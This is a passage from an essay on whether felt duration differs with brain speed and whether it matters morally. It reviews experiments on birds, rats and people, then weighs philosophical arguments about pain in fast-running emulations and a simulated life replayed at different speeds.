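The partial slowdown also has a limit. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes an experiment on seven male canaries in which cooling stretched the song smoothly until HVC was 5 °C colder than normal. With more cooling, many of the syllables broke into shorter pieces. A plausible reason is that the cold region fell out of sync with the warm ones around it. Speeding up only part of an emulation might cause the same problem, and could make the mind malfunction instead of run slightly faster.

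These experiments show that a brain process can keep its structure while its speed changes, as the argument from a uniform speed-up assumes. They don't show how long the song felt to the bird. The bird's ears and most of its brain stayed at their normal temperature, so presumably it heard itself singing slowly.

### Changing a rat's sense of time

Rats can report judgments about duration, which makes them more useful here than finches. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, trained rats to classify intervals as long or short and used electrodes to record from the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Neurons there fire in a regular sequence during each interval. When the sequence ran faster than usual, the rat tended to judge the interval as longer. A drug that silenced the striatum made the rats worse at telling durations apart.

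That left open whether the speed of the sequence caused the judgments. The Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023) describes how Tiago Monteiro, Joe Paton and colleagues tested this with a device that could cool or warm the striatum. They first checked in anaesthetised rats that cooling stretched the pattern of activity and warming compressed it, without otherwise disturbing it. They then trained rats to indicate whether two tones were more or less than 1.5 seconds apart. Cooling the striatum made the rats more likely to choose "short", and warming it made them more likely to choose "long".

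This is good evidence that the striatum's pace affects judged duration, but weak evidence that it affects felt duration, because the rats' movements did not speed up or slow down with the striatum. If someone secretly made your kitchen clock run fast, your estimates of how long things took would change without any change in how long they felt. Changing the striatum's pace may likewise have altered only an internal clock that the rats use to judge duration.

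### Fever, hot baths and cold water

Warming a person's whole body comes closer to speeding up a whole brain. The idea that body temperature sets the pace of time goes back at least to the physiologist Hudson Hoagland in the 1930s. Hoagland and Perkins (1935) argued that a single "chemical master reaction" controls people's estimates of short intervals. The apparent activation energy, a measure of how steeply a process speeds up with temperature, was 24,000 calories for time estimates and 29,400 for the heartbeat. Near normal body temperature, this means time estimates speed up by about 13% per degree and the heartbeat by about 17%. This difference suggests that people don't simply count heartbeats.

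*Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) summarises several later experiments. In one, Peter Hancock warmed people's heads with a heated helmet and asked them to indicate when 1, 11 and 41 seconds had passed. In another, Alan Baddeley had divers count to a minute before and after they got cold in the water. The last column below shows the change in counting pace divided by the change in temperature.

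| Task | Change in temperature | Time people actually let pass | Change in pace per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock: 1 second | 0.8 °C warmer | 0.981 seconds instead of 1.056 | about 10% |
| Hancock: 41 seconds | 0.8 °C warmer | 40.0 seconds instead of 46.0 | about 19% |
| Baddeley: 1 minute | 1.3 °C cooler | about 70 seconds instead of 64 | about 7% |

These changes are about the size one would expect if chemistry set the pace, although a single controlling reaction should give the same percentage each time. Jürgen Aschoff's results are harder to explain this way. He kept people in an underground isolation unit for several days and compared their time estimates with the natural rise and fall of their body temperature. A difference of a few tenths of a degree could accompany a full second's reduction in the time they took to produce a 10-second interval. That would be well over 20% per degree,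 too steep for most biochemistry. Daily changes in alertness may explain some of it.

Wearden and Penton-Voak's review *Feeling the heat* (1995) covered experiments from 1927 to 1993 and found that people's inner pace increased in almost every case when their temperature rose. Very few of the studies had cooled anyone. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought the most promising explanation was arousal rather than a direct effect of heat on a chemical clock, since people who are uncomfortably hot are also more aroused. In *Body temperature influences on time perception* (1993), Hancock also objected that a chemical clock should respond to temperature in the same way in every person, whereas earlier studies had shown the relationship mainly in group averages. Hancock found that the effect of head temperature wasn't linear, and that people's time estimates stayed about the same over a range of temperatures.

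If arousal just means a faster heartbeat, it can't be the whole explanation. Sixteen of Baddeley's 20 divers counted faster when they were warmer, but only 12 counted faster when their hearts beat faster, and that link was much weaker. But experimenters can change time estimates without heating people. After Penton-Voak, Edwards and colleagues played people a train of rapid clicks, the listeners judged short durations as if an inner clock were running about 10% faster.

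Does anything else speed up along with the inner clock? van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, provide some of the best evidence on this. They analysed data from 27 young men who sat up to the neck in a hot tub on two different days, once at 36 °C and once at 38 °C. The hotter bath raised their core temperature from about 37 °C towards the safety limit of 38.5 °C. Before the bath, after 20 minutes and near the end, the men did two tasks:

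- They pressed a button twice, trying to leave exactly one second between the presses.
- They chose which of two flickering circles flashed more often, with one second to answer.

Near the end of the hot bath, the men left shorter gaps between the two button presses. They also chose between the circles faster and seem to have made more mistakes. A mind running faster could choose sooner without losing accuracy, because it would take in the flashes more quickly. Van Maanen and colleagues therefore fitted a standard model of decision-making, in which the brain accumulates evidence until it has enough to choose. Heat lowered the amount of evidence the men waited for, but it didn't systematically change how fast they accumulated it. The men whose inner clocks sped up most in the hot bath accumulated evidence more slowly, possibly because they found the experiment difficult.

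So the men apparently behaved like people who thought their second was running out rather than people with faster minds. This is only one experiment, and the model can't separate the speed at which people take in information from a feeling of urgency that grows over the second. Still, the experiment didn't support a general speed-up, though a test of this sort could have.

Even if heat did speed up felt time, it could do so only over a small range. At 10% per degree, felt time would run about 1.6 times as fast in a high fever of 40 °C as at a dangerously low body temperature of 35 °C.

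### Falling from a tower

People who survive accidents often report a much larger change. In the Rethink Priorities report, Schukraft mentions a survey of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft, 15 of whom said that time had seemed to slow down. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) sorts the explanations into four groups. The senses might record more data per second, the brain might sample more of the data, it might process the samples faster, or memory might store the event in more detail. On the last explanation, experience is normal during the accident and seems slow only when the person remembers it.

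*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested the comparison between fear and slow-motion film. A camera that takes more pictures per second captures movements that would otherwise blur. If fear speeds up vision in the same way, frightened people should be able to see things that are normally too fast for them.

Their device was a display worn like a wristwatch, which switched rapidly between a number and its negative image. When the images alternate slowly, the number is easy to read. Above a certain speed, the two merge and the display looks blank. The team measured this threshold for 20 people and then set the display to switch slightly too fast for each of them, with a period 6 milliseconds shorter than their threshold. A winch lifted them to the top of a tower at an amusement park in Dallas, and they fell backwards for 31 metres,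 with no rope, into a net. The fall took 2.49 seconds, during which they tried to read the number. (The experimenters excluded someone who kept her eyes shut all the way down.)

Seven of the participants also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall took. After watching someone else fall, they timed an imagined fall at 2.17 seconds on average. After falling themselves, they timed their memory of it at 2.96 seconds on average, 36% longer.

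If their vision had sped up by 36%, they should have identified about 79% of the digits. They did significantly worse than that, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues conclude that fear doesn't slow down time as a whole, and suggest that people remember frightening events in more detail and therefore judge them to have lasted longer.

The first half of this conclusion seems right, at least for vision, because a true speed-up of 36% would have been hard to miss. The experiment would have missed a smaller effect, though. The average daytime threshold was 47.4 milliseconds, so a display switching every 41.4 milliseconds becomes readable only if vision speeds up by about 14%.

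The suggestion about memory is less secure. The experiment measured how finely people could see, not how much they thought. Phillips and Arstila attribute the slowing felt in accidents to faster thinking, which might happen without any change in the speed of vision. Only seven people estimated the fall's duration, and they did so afterward, so their estimates can't show how long it felt while it was happening. The volunteers also knew there was a net, so they may not have been frightened in the way a pilot is during an ejection.

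Fear doesn't always lengthen time estimates either. The title of *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* states the main results of its experiments. *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, mentions a study of novice skydivers in which the more frightened people afterwards gave longer estimates of the jump's duration, while the more excited ones gave shorter estimates. If strong emotion simply sped up the brain, we would expect fear and excitement to push the estimates in the same direction.

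### When one kind of time stretches and another doesn't

A milder version of the slow-motion effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. Someone watches a series of identical pictures and then a different one, all shown for the same length of time. The unexpected picture, or oddball, usually seems to last longer than the others. One explanation is that it attracts more attention.

Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman tested whether the oddball slows perceived time in general. If it did, a flickering light should seem to flicker more slowly while the oddball is on the screen, and a tone should sound lower. Stetson and colleagues report that neither happened. Only the picture's apparent duration increased. The pitch result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the inner ear sorts sounds by frequency before the brain receives them, so even a faster brain might hear the same note. The flicker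 result doesn't have this problem.

Flicker can make a light seem to last longer. A light that flickers four times per second for 2 seconds seems to last about as long as a steady light shown for 2.7 seconds. The effect disappears when the flicker is too fast to see, even if the brain still responds to it. People seem to use the changes they notice to judge how much time has passed. Flicker stretches judged duration about as much as in the tower, but without frightening people or speeding up their brains.

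Boredom can make time feel slow without changing how accurately people estimate its length. Schukraft cites an experiment in which people circled numbers on a page. Those who were bored said the time had passed slowly, but they estimated its length as accurately as the others did.

So at least three things can change separately: how long people judge an event to have lasted, how slowly time seems to pass, and how well they can see rapid events as separate. This makes it hard to infer felt duration from a single measurement, but it doesn't refute the proportional rule, because a uniform speed-up would presumably change all three together.

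### How long is a frame of experience?

If the frame theory of felt duration is right, researchers could in principle measure felt duration by finding and counting the frames. Several lines of research have produced candidate frames, but these differ in length.

Hines and colleagues report that early psychological work put the shortest perceptual moment in human vision at about 54 or 55 milliseconds. They also discuss a longer candidate for such a moment in rats, the theta cycle, a hippocampal rhythm that repeats about eight times per second. In one experiment, recordings from rats approaching a fork in a track showed activity representing the left branch in one cycle, the right branch in the next, then the left again, until the activity settled on one side. The rats seemed to consider one option per cycle of about 125 milliseconds.

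The theta rhythm also speeds up with temperature. In an early study of awake rats between 24 and 42 °C, the correlation between temperature and theta frequency averaged 0.96. Hines and colleagues think that something similar happens in humans, and that people let less time pass when they are hot because they reach the usual number of cycles sooner. If each cycle were also a frame of experience, a warm rat would have more experience per second than a cold one. But theta also speeds up when a rat runs. Hines and colleagues presume that the brain corrects for this, since otherwise an interval would seem to end sooner for a running animal than for a slowly walking one. With such a correction, the brain's estimate of elapsed time would depend on more than the number of cycles.

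In humans, the most popular candidate is the alpha rhythm, which repeats about ten times per second and is strongest at the back of the head. In 2020 Giovanna Mioni and colleagues tried to change its speed in 18 people. They learned what 600 milliseconds looked like on a screen, and then judged whether other intervals were the same length. While they did this, a weak alternating current passed through the back of the head, either at the person's own alpha frequency or at 2 Hz above or below it. Intervals seemed longer when the current's frequency was higher.

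This result fits the idea that alpha acts as a sampling rate for vision, but it fits equally well with a faster internal clock that changes only judgments of time, as in the rats with a warmed striatum. The experiment also used only one short visual interval, and it doesn't show that the participants thought or heard any faster.

Michael Herzog and colleagues argued in 2020 for much longer frames. Part of their evidence comes from displays in which lines seem to move outwards from the centre of a screen. The lower half of the first line is shifted slightly to one side, and a later line has the opposite shift. The two shifts cancel out in what people see, even when the lines are several hundred milliseconds apart, so the later line affects how people see the earlier one. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the brain processes the display continuously and unconsciously, and then produces a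 conscious percept that can cover up to about 450 milliseconds.

A person has between about two and about 18 frames per second, depending on which of these results is used. If Herzog's version is right, counting percepts would also be a poor way to measure felt duration, because a percept can represent how long something lasted as one of its features, much as it represents colour. Two percepts could therefore represent very different durations. This is closer to Lee's atomic view than to the frame theory.

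### Do other species live at a different speed?

Even if human experiments can change felt speed by only a few per cent, other species might show larger differences. The most common measure is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency*, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady, which is about 60 Hz in humans. Pied flycatchers, small birds that catch insects in the air, can see flicker at up to 146 Hz, and some insects respond to flicker at 200 to 350 Hz. If these rates directly reflect how finely each animal sees in time, a flycatcher's vision is 2.4 times finer than ours, and the fastest insects' vision is nearly six times finer.

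An animal needs fast eyes to see fast flicker, but fast eyes don't guarantee fast experience. Many of the insect figures come from electrical recordings of the eye, which show what the eye sends to the brain, and this can differ greatly from what the animal perceives. Stetson and colleagues note that some cells in a cat's retina keep up with flicker at around 120 Hz, and that the main limits on flicker perception lie deeper in the brain. Human vision also has more than one limit. People can tell that a light is flickering up to about 60 Hz, but above about 10 Hz they can't accurately tell whether two flickering lights are in step.

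Flicker thresholds also change with viewing conditions. In the tower experiment, the average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds for people tested in daylight and 33.4 milliseconds for those tested at night, presumably because the glowing digits stood out better in the dark. By this measure, the night group's vision was 42% faster, a larger difference than the 36% stretch in felt duration that the experiment set out to explain. It would be unreasonable to conclude that the night group experienced 42% more time.

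Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues measured flicker thresholds in healthy volunteers in *The speed of sight*, and Haarlem's doctoral thesis reports that these thresholds vary substantially between people, too, but stay stable over time. If flicker thresholds tracked felt speed, some people would have noticeably more experience in every hour of their lives. That can't be ruled out, since they would have nothing to compare it with. But we would expect them to think and react faster in general, and a flicker test alone can't show that.

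Reaction times have similar problems. Schukraft cites a study in which the smallest land mammals reacted about 17 times faster than the largest. Some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, while a person takes 30 to 50 to blink at a puff of air. But small animals have shorter nerves and lighter limbs, so they can react sooner without thinking any faster. The quickest reactions are reflexes, which may not involve experience. The star-nosed mole takes 120 milliseconds to respond to touch, only 20 to 40% faster than a human.

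Schukraft combines evidence of this kind and gives explicit probabilities, which is useful because they show how much weight the author puts on it:

- There is about a 70% chance that felt speed differs significantly between species. This means that some animals spend at least half their waking lives at a rate of felt time at least twice that of some other animals.
- In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, the estimate is about a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt speed under ideal conditions. Evolution could have produced the differences in thresholds for reasons that have nothing to do with felt time.
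- The differences between species probably span no more than a factor of 100, with humans somewhere near the middle. Songbirds and honeybees may have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

The 70% figure is for a modest claim, since it requires only one pair of species in the animal kingdom to differ by a factor of two. Some of the support for it is also indirect, such as reports that time slows down in accidents, and the tower experiment gives reason to doubt that those reports are literally true. Schukraft expected that another hundred hours of reading would change the estimate by no more than ten percentage points, but thought that new experiments could move it below 50% or above 90%.

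The figure of 2 to 10 for songbirds and honeybees rests on several measures that agree, which is better than flicker alone. But the measures aren't fully independent, because a small flying animal needs quick eyes, nerves and muscles to avoid crashing, whether or not it has more experience per second.

Even the top of this range is 100 times slower than a kilo-em. The speed factor also doesn't apply to a flycatcher, because a flycatcher isn't a human mind on faster hardware. If flycatchers do live through more felt time per second than people, some of the difference could come from what their brains compute rather than how fast. The cooled finches come closer to the comparison needed to test the proportional rule, since each bird sang the same song at two speeds. But only a small part of each brain slowed down, and nobody could ask the birds how long the song felt.

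## Is a pain worse because it feels longer?

Suppose a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain experiences 1,000 times more felt time. Its pain would be 1,000 times worse per hour only if the badness of a pain depends on how long it feels. Many writers treat this dependence as obvious, but Mogensen, the most thorough critic of the idea, thinks it is not obvious once we ask what felt duration is. His argument works well against the claim that a pain gets worse because time seems to drag, but less well against the claim that a fast emulation has more pain per hour because it has more experience per hour.

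### The case for felt time

The intuition that a pain is worse if it feels longer is strongest in Lee's choice between two equally intense hours of pain, one with all the processing in your brain running at double speed. Lee thinks you have a reason to choose the normal-speed session because it feels shorter, even if it lasts considerably longer by the clock. A 90-minute session at normal speed would feel 30 minutes shorter than a 60-minute session at double speed, which would feel like 120 minutes.

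People often ignore how long a pain lasted when they look back on it, which might suggest that they don't care about its duration. Lee mentions experiments in which people preferred a pain with a milder stretch added at the end to the same pain without it. He answers that most people would agree, on reflection, that adding something bad to the end of an experience can't make it better. Also, in some studies where people chose between future pains, they did treat longer pains as worse.

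A bigger problem is that the example describes the fast hour as "subjectively exactly like two hours" of ordinary pain, which already assumes most of the conclusion. Lee himself ends up doubting this description. On his atomic view, a stretch of pain has no felt length of its own. It is a series of short experiences, and these are equally intense in both sessions, so the sessions match moment by moment. The faster brain might have more thoughts during its hour and might later think the hour had dragged, but Lee regards these as facts about other mental states, not about the pain.

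In the Rethink Priorities report, Schukraft gives a reason for the intuition that a pain is worse if it feels longer. Two people might receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain. The pain each person feels is what matters, not the strength of the shock. Schukraft asks why, if we measure intensity from the subject's point of view, we shouldn't measure duration the same way. A mind that has more subjective moments of pain in an hour would then suffer more in that hour.

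Mogensen answers this in a forum summary of his work, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. Suppose you touch a hot stove for one second and the burn hurts for an hour. The intensity that matters is that of the pain, not the temperature of the stove, and the duration that matters is the hour of pain, not the second of contact. But we can measure that hour with an ordinary clock. The analogy would support felt duration only if what mattered about intensity were how intense the pain *seems*, as opposed to how intense it is, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

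This seems right, so the analogy neither supports the felt-time view nor counts against it. Schukraft also suggests telling real changes in felt time from illusory ones by asking whether the change matters morally. That test may be useful for sorting cases, but it can't also be evidence that real changes matter.

The intuition applies only to the part of welfare that consists of experiences. In the forum discussion of Mogensen's 2023 working paper, a commenter imagines two people who have the same wishes and live nearly the same life over the same number of years, but one has twice the subjective rate of experience. Both want to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world. If welfare consists of getting what you want, the faster person's marriage doesn't seem to count twice as much.

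### Mogensen's challenge

Mogensen argues against the claim that, when two pains have the same intensity, objective duration and other relevant properties, the one that feels longer is worse. He takes the best theories of felt duration and asks whether what each one describes could make a pain worse. He thinks we need these theories because our ordinary grasp of felt duration is so poor. For instance, some psychologists suspect that people who say time flew by have often merely looked at a clock and noticed that it was later than they thought.

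The answer matters for humans too. Time tends to feel slow when we are in pain and fast when we are enjoying ourselves. If felt duration counts, an hour of pain will usually outweigh an hour of equally intense pleasure. Mogensen notes that this would explain why some philosophers think pains are worse than pleasures are good. Vacchablogga draws the medical implication that making time seem to pass twice as fast during a pain would do as much good as halving its actual duration.

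### If felt duration is the pace of thought

On the cognitivist theory, time feels slow when we think unusually fast compared with the events around us. Suppose two people have equally intense toothaches for ten minutes, but one has twice as many thoughts, memories and mental images in that time. Mogensen claims that this difference doesn't make the toothache any worse in itself. On this theory, a drug that made a painful hour feel shorter would work by slowing the patient's thoughts, and it is hard to believe that slower thoughts alone would be as good as half an hour less pain.

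He accepts that faster thinking might make a toothache worse indirectly. Someone whose mind is racing may pay more attention to the pain, dread what comes next or imagine the worst, and all of these can make the pain more intense. But that extra badness is already counted as part of the pain's intensity.

One objection is that any theory of felt duration might make it sound unimportant, just as describing pain as a pattern of firing neurons leaves out everything that seems bad about it. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than neural activity, and that we know from our own experience what pain is like. We had no such clear idea of felt duration, which is why we looked for a theory of it. Cognitivism also describes felt duration in terms of thoughts and awareness, which we know from our own experience, so there is less reason to suspect that the description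 leaves out what matters.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, the forum thesis that defends felt time, grants much of this but questions the intuition about racing thoughts. It compares the intuition to an experiment in which people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. A combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, but the extra detail made the story easier to picture. Similarly, when asked to imagine thinking faster, we picture an ordinary racing mind rather than a speed-up of every thought, including the basic ones that set the pace at which the world appears to move.

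Mogensen's point is also hard to apply to emulations for a simpler reason. In the toothache case, the thoughts speed up while the pain stays the same, but speeding up an emulation speeds up both. A headache that throbbed once per second would throb 1,000 times per second in a kilo-em. Even if the speed of the thoughts alongside a pain doesn't matter, the speed of the pain itself might. And if the emulation lives in an equally fast virtual world, its thoughts don't speed up relative to the events around it, so time wouldn't feel slow to it on the cognitivist theory.

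### Measuring pain by the amount of subject

The thesis also gives a positive reason why the pace of thought might matter, based on a distinction between two views of welfare. On the *container view*, welfare is the basic thing of value, and people matter as the places where it occurs. On the *subject view*, people matter first, and pain is bad because it is bad for someone. The author thinks the container view leads naturally to measuring pain by the clock. On the subject view, we should instead ask how much subject each bit of pain happens to.

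Let E(t) be the intensity of a pain at time t. The container view adds it up over clock time:

∫ E(t) dt

Now let T(t) be the amount of subject that has unfolded by time t, so that T′(t) is the rate at which it unfolds. The subject view gives

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

The author suggests that the basic stream of thought measures the amount of subject. For an emulation with speed factor s, T′ then equals s, so the second formula gives the same amount of pain as the felt-time view. The reason is different, though. On this account, the pain is worse because more of someone's mental life takes place while it lasts, not because it feels longer.

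According to the thesis, Mogensen's main worry about this proposal is that we might be our feelings rather than our thoughts. The author finds this hard to answer. A being with feelings but no thoughts could still matter a great deal, and it is harder to see why a machine that thinks but feels nothing would matter.

The formula also has the odd consequence that agony hardly counts if the person is too stunned to think, because T′ is then close to zero. One could reply that perceiving the pain is part of the stream used to measure the subject. That would avoid the problem, but the measure would then depend on the pace of pain processing, and we would again need a reason why that pace matters.

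The author's other reply to Mogensen is about measurement. Suppose a brain processes 100 hormone molecules one after another, taking two seconds over each. It finishes in 200 seconds, or 100 if it runs at double speed. If we check once per second how many molecules the brain is processing and add up the results, we get 200 for the slow brain and 100 for the fast one, although both have processed 100 molecules. The author thinks that measuring experience by the clock makes the same mistake, because it takes snapshots at regular intervals and weights them all equally.

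This example shows how a slower process can wrongly seem to contain more. But it works because we can count molecules without measuring time, and nobody has found an equivalent for pain. Pain might be more like light from a lamp. A lamp gives twice as much light in two hours as in one, however fast the processes inside it are. The author acknowledges several gaps of this kind. For example, one part of the mind might set the rate of consciousness while another explains why time feels fast or slow.

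### If felt duration is a number of frames

On the frame theory, a pain feels longer when it fills more separate frames of experience. This may seem to make it worse, because if each frame is an indivisible unit of pain, more frames add up to more pain.

Mogensen's objection comes from minds whose experience is continuous, for which the frame theory has no good way to count. Each of the three possible answers has absurd results for pain:

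| Number of frames in a continuous pain | What follows |
|---|---|
| No number at all | Nobody can say whether eight hours of agony in this mind is worse than one frame of mild pain in a human |
| Infinitely many | One second of mild pain in this mind outweighs any finite amount of human agony of the same kind |
| One for each unbroken period of consciousness | Eight hours of pain is no worse than one second, if the mind is unconscious before and after |

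This shows that the number of frames can't be the basic measure of pain for every possible mind, though frames may still matter in minds that have them. A defender of the frame theory who counts frames for some minds and seconds for others needs a way to convert between the two, which the theory doesn't provide.

Mogensen therefore looks for a further reason why a pain would be worse if it filled more frames. He finds two candidates, one based on the detail that frames reveal and one based on gaps between them.

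### Could more frames reveal worse peaks?

A mind with shorter frames can follow faster changes in a pain. Following them could make the pain worse for that mind if a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity, as some philosophers believe.

Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, and a burn switches between intensities of 8 and 2 every 50 milliseconds. A mind with 50-millisecond frames feels both levels, so the average badness is (64 + 4)/2 = 34. A mind with 100-millisecond frames might blur the two levels into a steady 5, which has a badness of 25. The first mind's pain is 36% worse, although the average intensity is the same. If badness equalled intensity, the two pains would be equally bad.

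Mogensen acknowledges that the blurring is a guess. If a longer frame registered the highest level within it instead of the average, the slower mind would feel a steady 8. The badness of its pain would then be 64, nearly twice that of the faster mind's pain.

Even if the guess is right, this explanation doesn't apply to every pain. A steady ache feels the same however finely a mind divides it, so extra frames don't make it worse. There is also no reason for the effect to grow in proportion to speed. In the example, 50-millisecond frames already show both levels of the burn, and frames a thousand times shorter would show nothing more.

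An emulation in an equally fast virtual world feels the same peaks of pain as it would at human speed. With s = 1,000, its frames last 50 microseconds, but the pain from its burn also changes every 50 microseconds.

### Could more frames fill the gaps?

In the other explanation, consciousness switches on and off. Each frame of pain is a short burst, followed by a gap in which the person feels nothing. If the frames came faster but stayed the same length, the gaps would shrink, and the pain would clearly be worse because it would fill more of each second.

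We might not notice such gaps, because an experience of continuous pain might not itself be continuous, just as an experience of something red isn't itself red. But there is little evidence for gaps. Michael Herzog and colleagues, who argue for long frames, write as if there are gaps between them. Mogensen replies that their results show only that the *content* of experience changes in jumps. Consciousness could work like an LCD screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it.

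If the gaps exist, they limit how much worse a pain can get. Suppose each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Pain then fills x/(x + y) of the time, and the most it can ever fill is all of it. The pain can therefore grow by a factor of at most

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

For example, take frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 80, which is ten frames per second. The limit is 1 + 80/20 = 5:

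| Frames per second | Length of each gap | Pain in each second | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 ms | 200 ms | 1 |
| 20 | 30 ms | 400 ms | 2 |
| 40 | 5 ms | 800 ms | 4 |
| 50 | none | 1,000 ms | 5 |

At 50 frames per second, 20-millisecond frames fill the whole second. At higher rates, the frames have to be shorter, and their total duration stays at 1,000 milliseconds.

This explanation could make a pain a million times worse only if human consciousness were almost entirely gaps. At ten frames per second, each frame could last only 100 nanoseconds, far less time than a neuron needs to react. A person awake for 16 hours a day would be conscious for about 28 minutes in an 80-year life. So the explanation can't support multipliers in the millions unless we are almost completely wrong about how much of our lives we experience.

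The result is even worse for the felt-time view if the whole emulation speeds up uniformly. Mogensen says he knows of no reason why frames should keep their length when they come more often, and in this case they would get shorter. With s = 1,000, the frames in the example would last 20 microseconds and the gaps 80 microseconds. The emulation would have 10,000 frames per second, but they would still fill only 200 milliseconds of each second, as they do at human speed.

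Raising a processor's clock speed might close the gaps between experiences without shortening the experiences themselves. A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* points out that a higher clock speed shortens the wait before the next step but doesn't make signals move faster through the chip. If signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to get through and the chip then waits 0.8 nanoseconds, removing the wait makes it run five times faster. If the mind feels nothing during the wait, pain would then fill up to five times as much of each second. Any further speed-up would need faster parts, so the limit of 1 + y/x applies here too.

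It is unclear whether a mind feels nothing during such waits. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a question from the philosopher Derek Shiller about a computation that someone pauses mid-experience for 1,000 years. The experience might stretch over the whole period, or the subject might feel nothing during it. The second answer seems far more plausible for a long pause, since nothing is happening in the machine. But a single processor step is very different from a whole experience, so it is harder to say whether billions of tiny waits within one experience count as gaps in it.

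Mogensen finally argues that gaps, even if they exist, don't support the felt-time view. If gaps explain why a pain feels longer, that pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

### What if frames take no time at all?

The limit of 1 + y/x assumes that frames have some length. The thesis credits Michael St. Jules with a way around this limit. If frames are instantaneous, their lengths always add up to zero, so we have to count the frames instead. A million times as many frames would then mean a million times as much pain.

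This avoids the limit, but experience seems unlikely to work this way. Even the firing of a neuron is spread over time. According to the thesis, different senses also probably have separate frames. If frames had no length, those from two senses would almost never coincide unless something kept them exactly synchronized. It would then be hard to explain how anyone could feel a pain and hear a voice at the same moment.

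Instantaneous frames do cause trouble for the clock-time view. If a mind's pain consisted entirely of instants with gaps between them, its total clock time would be zero, so on that view the pain would count for nothing. In the discussion under *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen calls this an interesting objection, since such a pain surely has to count for something. He wonders whether it belongs with other puzzles about things that have zero size but still exist, such as possible events with zero probability.

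Counting frames gives absurd results for continuous minds, as does adding up clock time for minds made of instants. A commenter suggests comparing total clock time first and using the number of frames only to break ties. This rule gives an answer in both cases, but it makes even the briefest continuous pain worse than any number of instantaneous ones.

### Does clock time win by default?

No reply to Mogensen's 2025 article seems to have been published, and the thesis and the forum comments respond to the 2023 version. In the introduction, Mogensen says that he gives no positive argument for measuring pain by clock time. He finds that view more plausible than it first appears, but he also takes seriously the idea that neither felt nor objective duration matters in itself, and that something else explains why longer pains are worse.

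On Lee's theory, clock time could also fail to measure how bad a pain is. If one constant pain lasts 5 minutes and another of the same intensity lasts 15, we can pair each moment of the first with a moment of the second that feels exactly the same. If clock time isn't part of what an experience is like, nothing in how the two pains feel makes the longer one worse. Lee recognizes that this would disturb hedonists and anyone else who wants to add up amounts of pain. Most people will have less confidence in any theory of experience than in the claim that 15 minutes of pain is worse than 5.

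The obvious argument for measuring pain by clock time is that ten minutes of pain contains two five-minute stretches, and so more pain than five minutes does. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and everything else isn't equal when felt time passes at different rates. This reply shows that the clock-time view isn't true by definition, but it doesn't show that the felt rate matters.

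Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that felt speed differs between species in morally relevant ways. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen suggests 10 to 30%, although he is no more sceptical than Schukraft that felt speed varies. If he accepts a 70% chance that it varies, his figures imply that any variation has a 14 to 43% chance of mattering morally. He says that these views are neither very stable nor especially well considered.

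He argues by elimination, so a theory he hasn't considered could still make felt duration matter. He admits this and challenges readers to find one. For emulations, though, this may be the wrong challenge. Both theories start from what changes when time *feels* unusually slow, and it needn't feel slow to a kilo-em in a fast virtual world. A defender can say that the kilo-em has more pain per hour because it gets through more of the same experiences, whether or not any of them seems long. Neither the toothache with racing thoughts nor the limit on gaps refutes that claim. It depends on whether the same experiences contain the same amount of pain when they take less time. Mogensen takes up that question with his imaginary case of Simone, whose life people simulate at many different speeds.

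## Is the same life worth as much at every running speed?

Mogensen imagines a woman named Simone. Throughout her life, tiny probes in her nervous system record everything her neurons do, down to the level of molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to build a detailed simulation of her neural activity and run it several times at different speeds. Some runs take less than an hour, and others take decades.

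Suppose Simone lived for 80 years. With s = 1 the simulation also takes 80 years, and with s = 10^6 it takes 42 minutes. Both runs perform the same computation. If a digital mind can be conscious, each run presumably creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences, including a migraine that lasts a day in the slow run and about 86 milliseconds in the fast one.

Mogensen asks whether the 42-minute life contains as much welfare as the 80-year life, but considers only the part of welfare that depends on how Simone's experiences feel. This leaves out anything else that might make a life go well, such as achievements.

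### The replay argument

Many people answer yes, and think the case strongly supports the felt-time view. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Every run contains the same experiences, but they take up far more clock time on some runs than on others.
2. Simone's experiences add the same amount of welfare on every run.
3. The best explanation is that felt duration determines how much a pleasure or pain adds, because felt duration is the same on every run and clock time isn't.
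4. So we should measure pleasures and pains by their felt duration.

Mogensen grants that step 3 is plausible if step 2 is true, but he doesn't think we should believe step 2. He considers two arguments for it, one based on how the lives seem to Simone and one based on the computation that produces them, and tries to show that both fail. If he succeeds, step 2 might still be true, but the replay argument would need other support for it.

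However, step 3 may be weaker than he allows. Lowering a chip's clock speed only lengthens the waits between its steps, and a commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* compares these waits to periods of unconsciousness. If this comparison is right and the two runs differ only in clock speed, Simone's experiences fill the same amount of clock time in both. The clock-time view would then also imply that the two lives are equally good, so their equality would not be evidence for the felt-time view.

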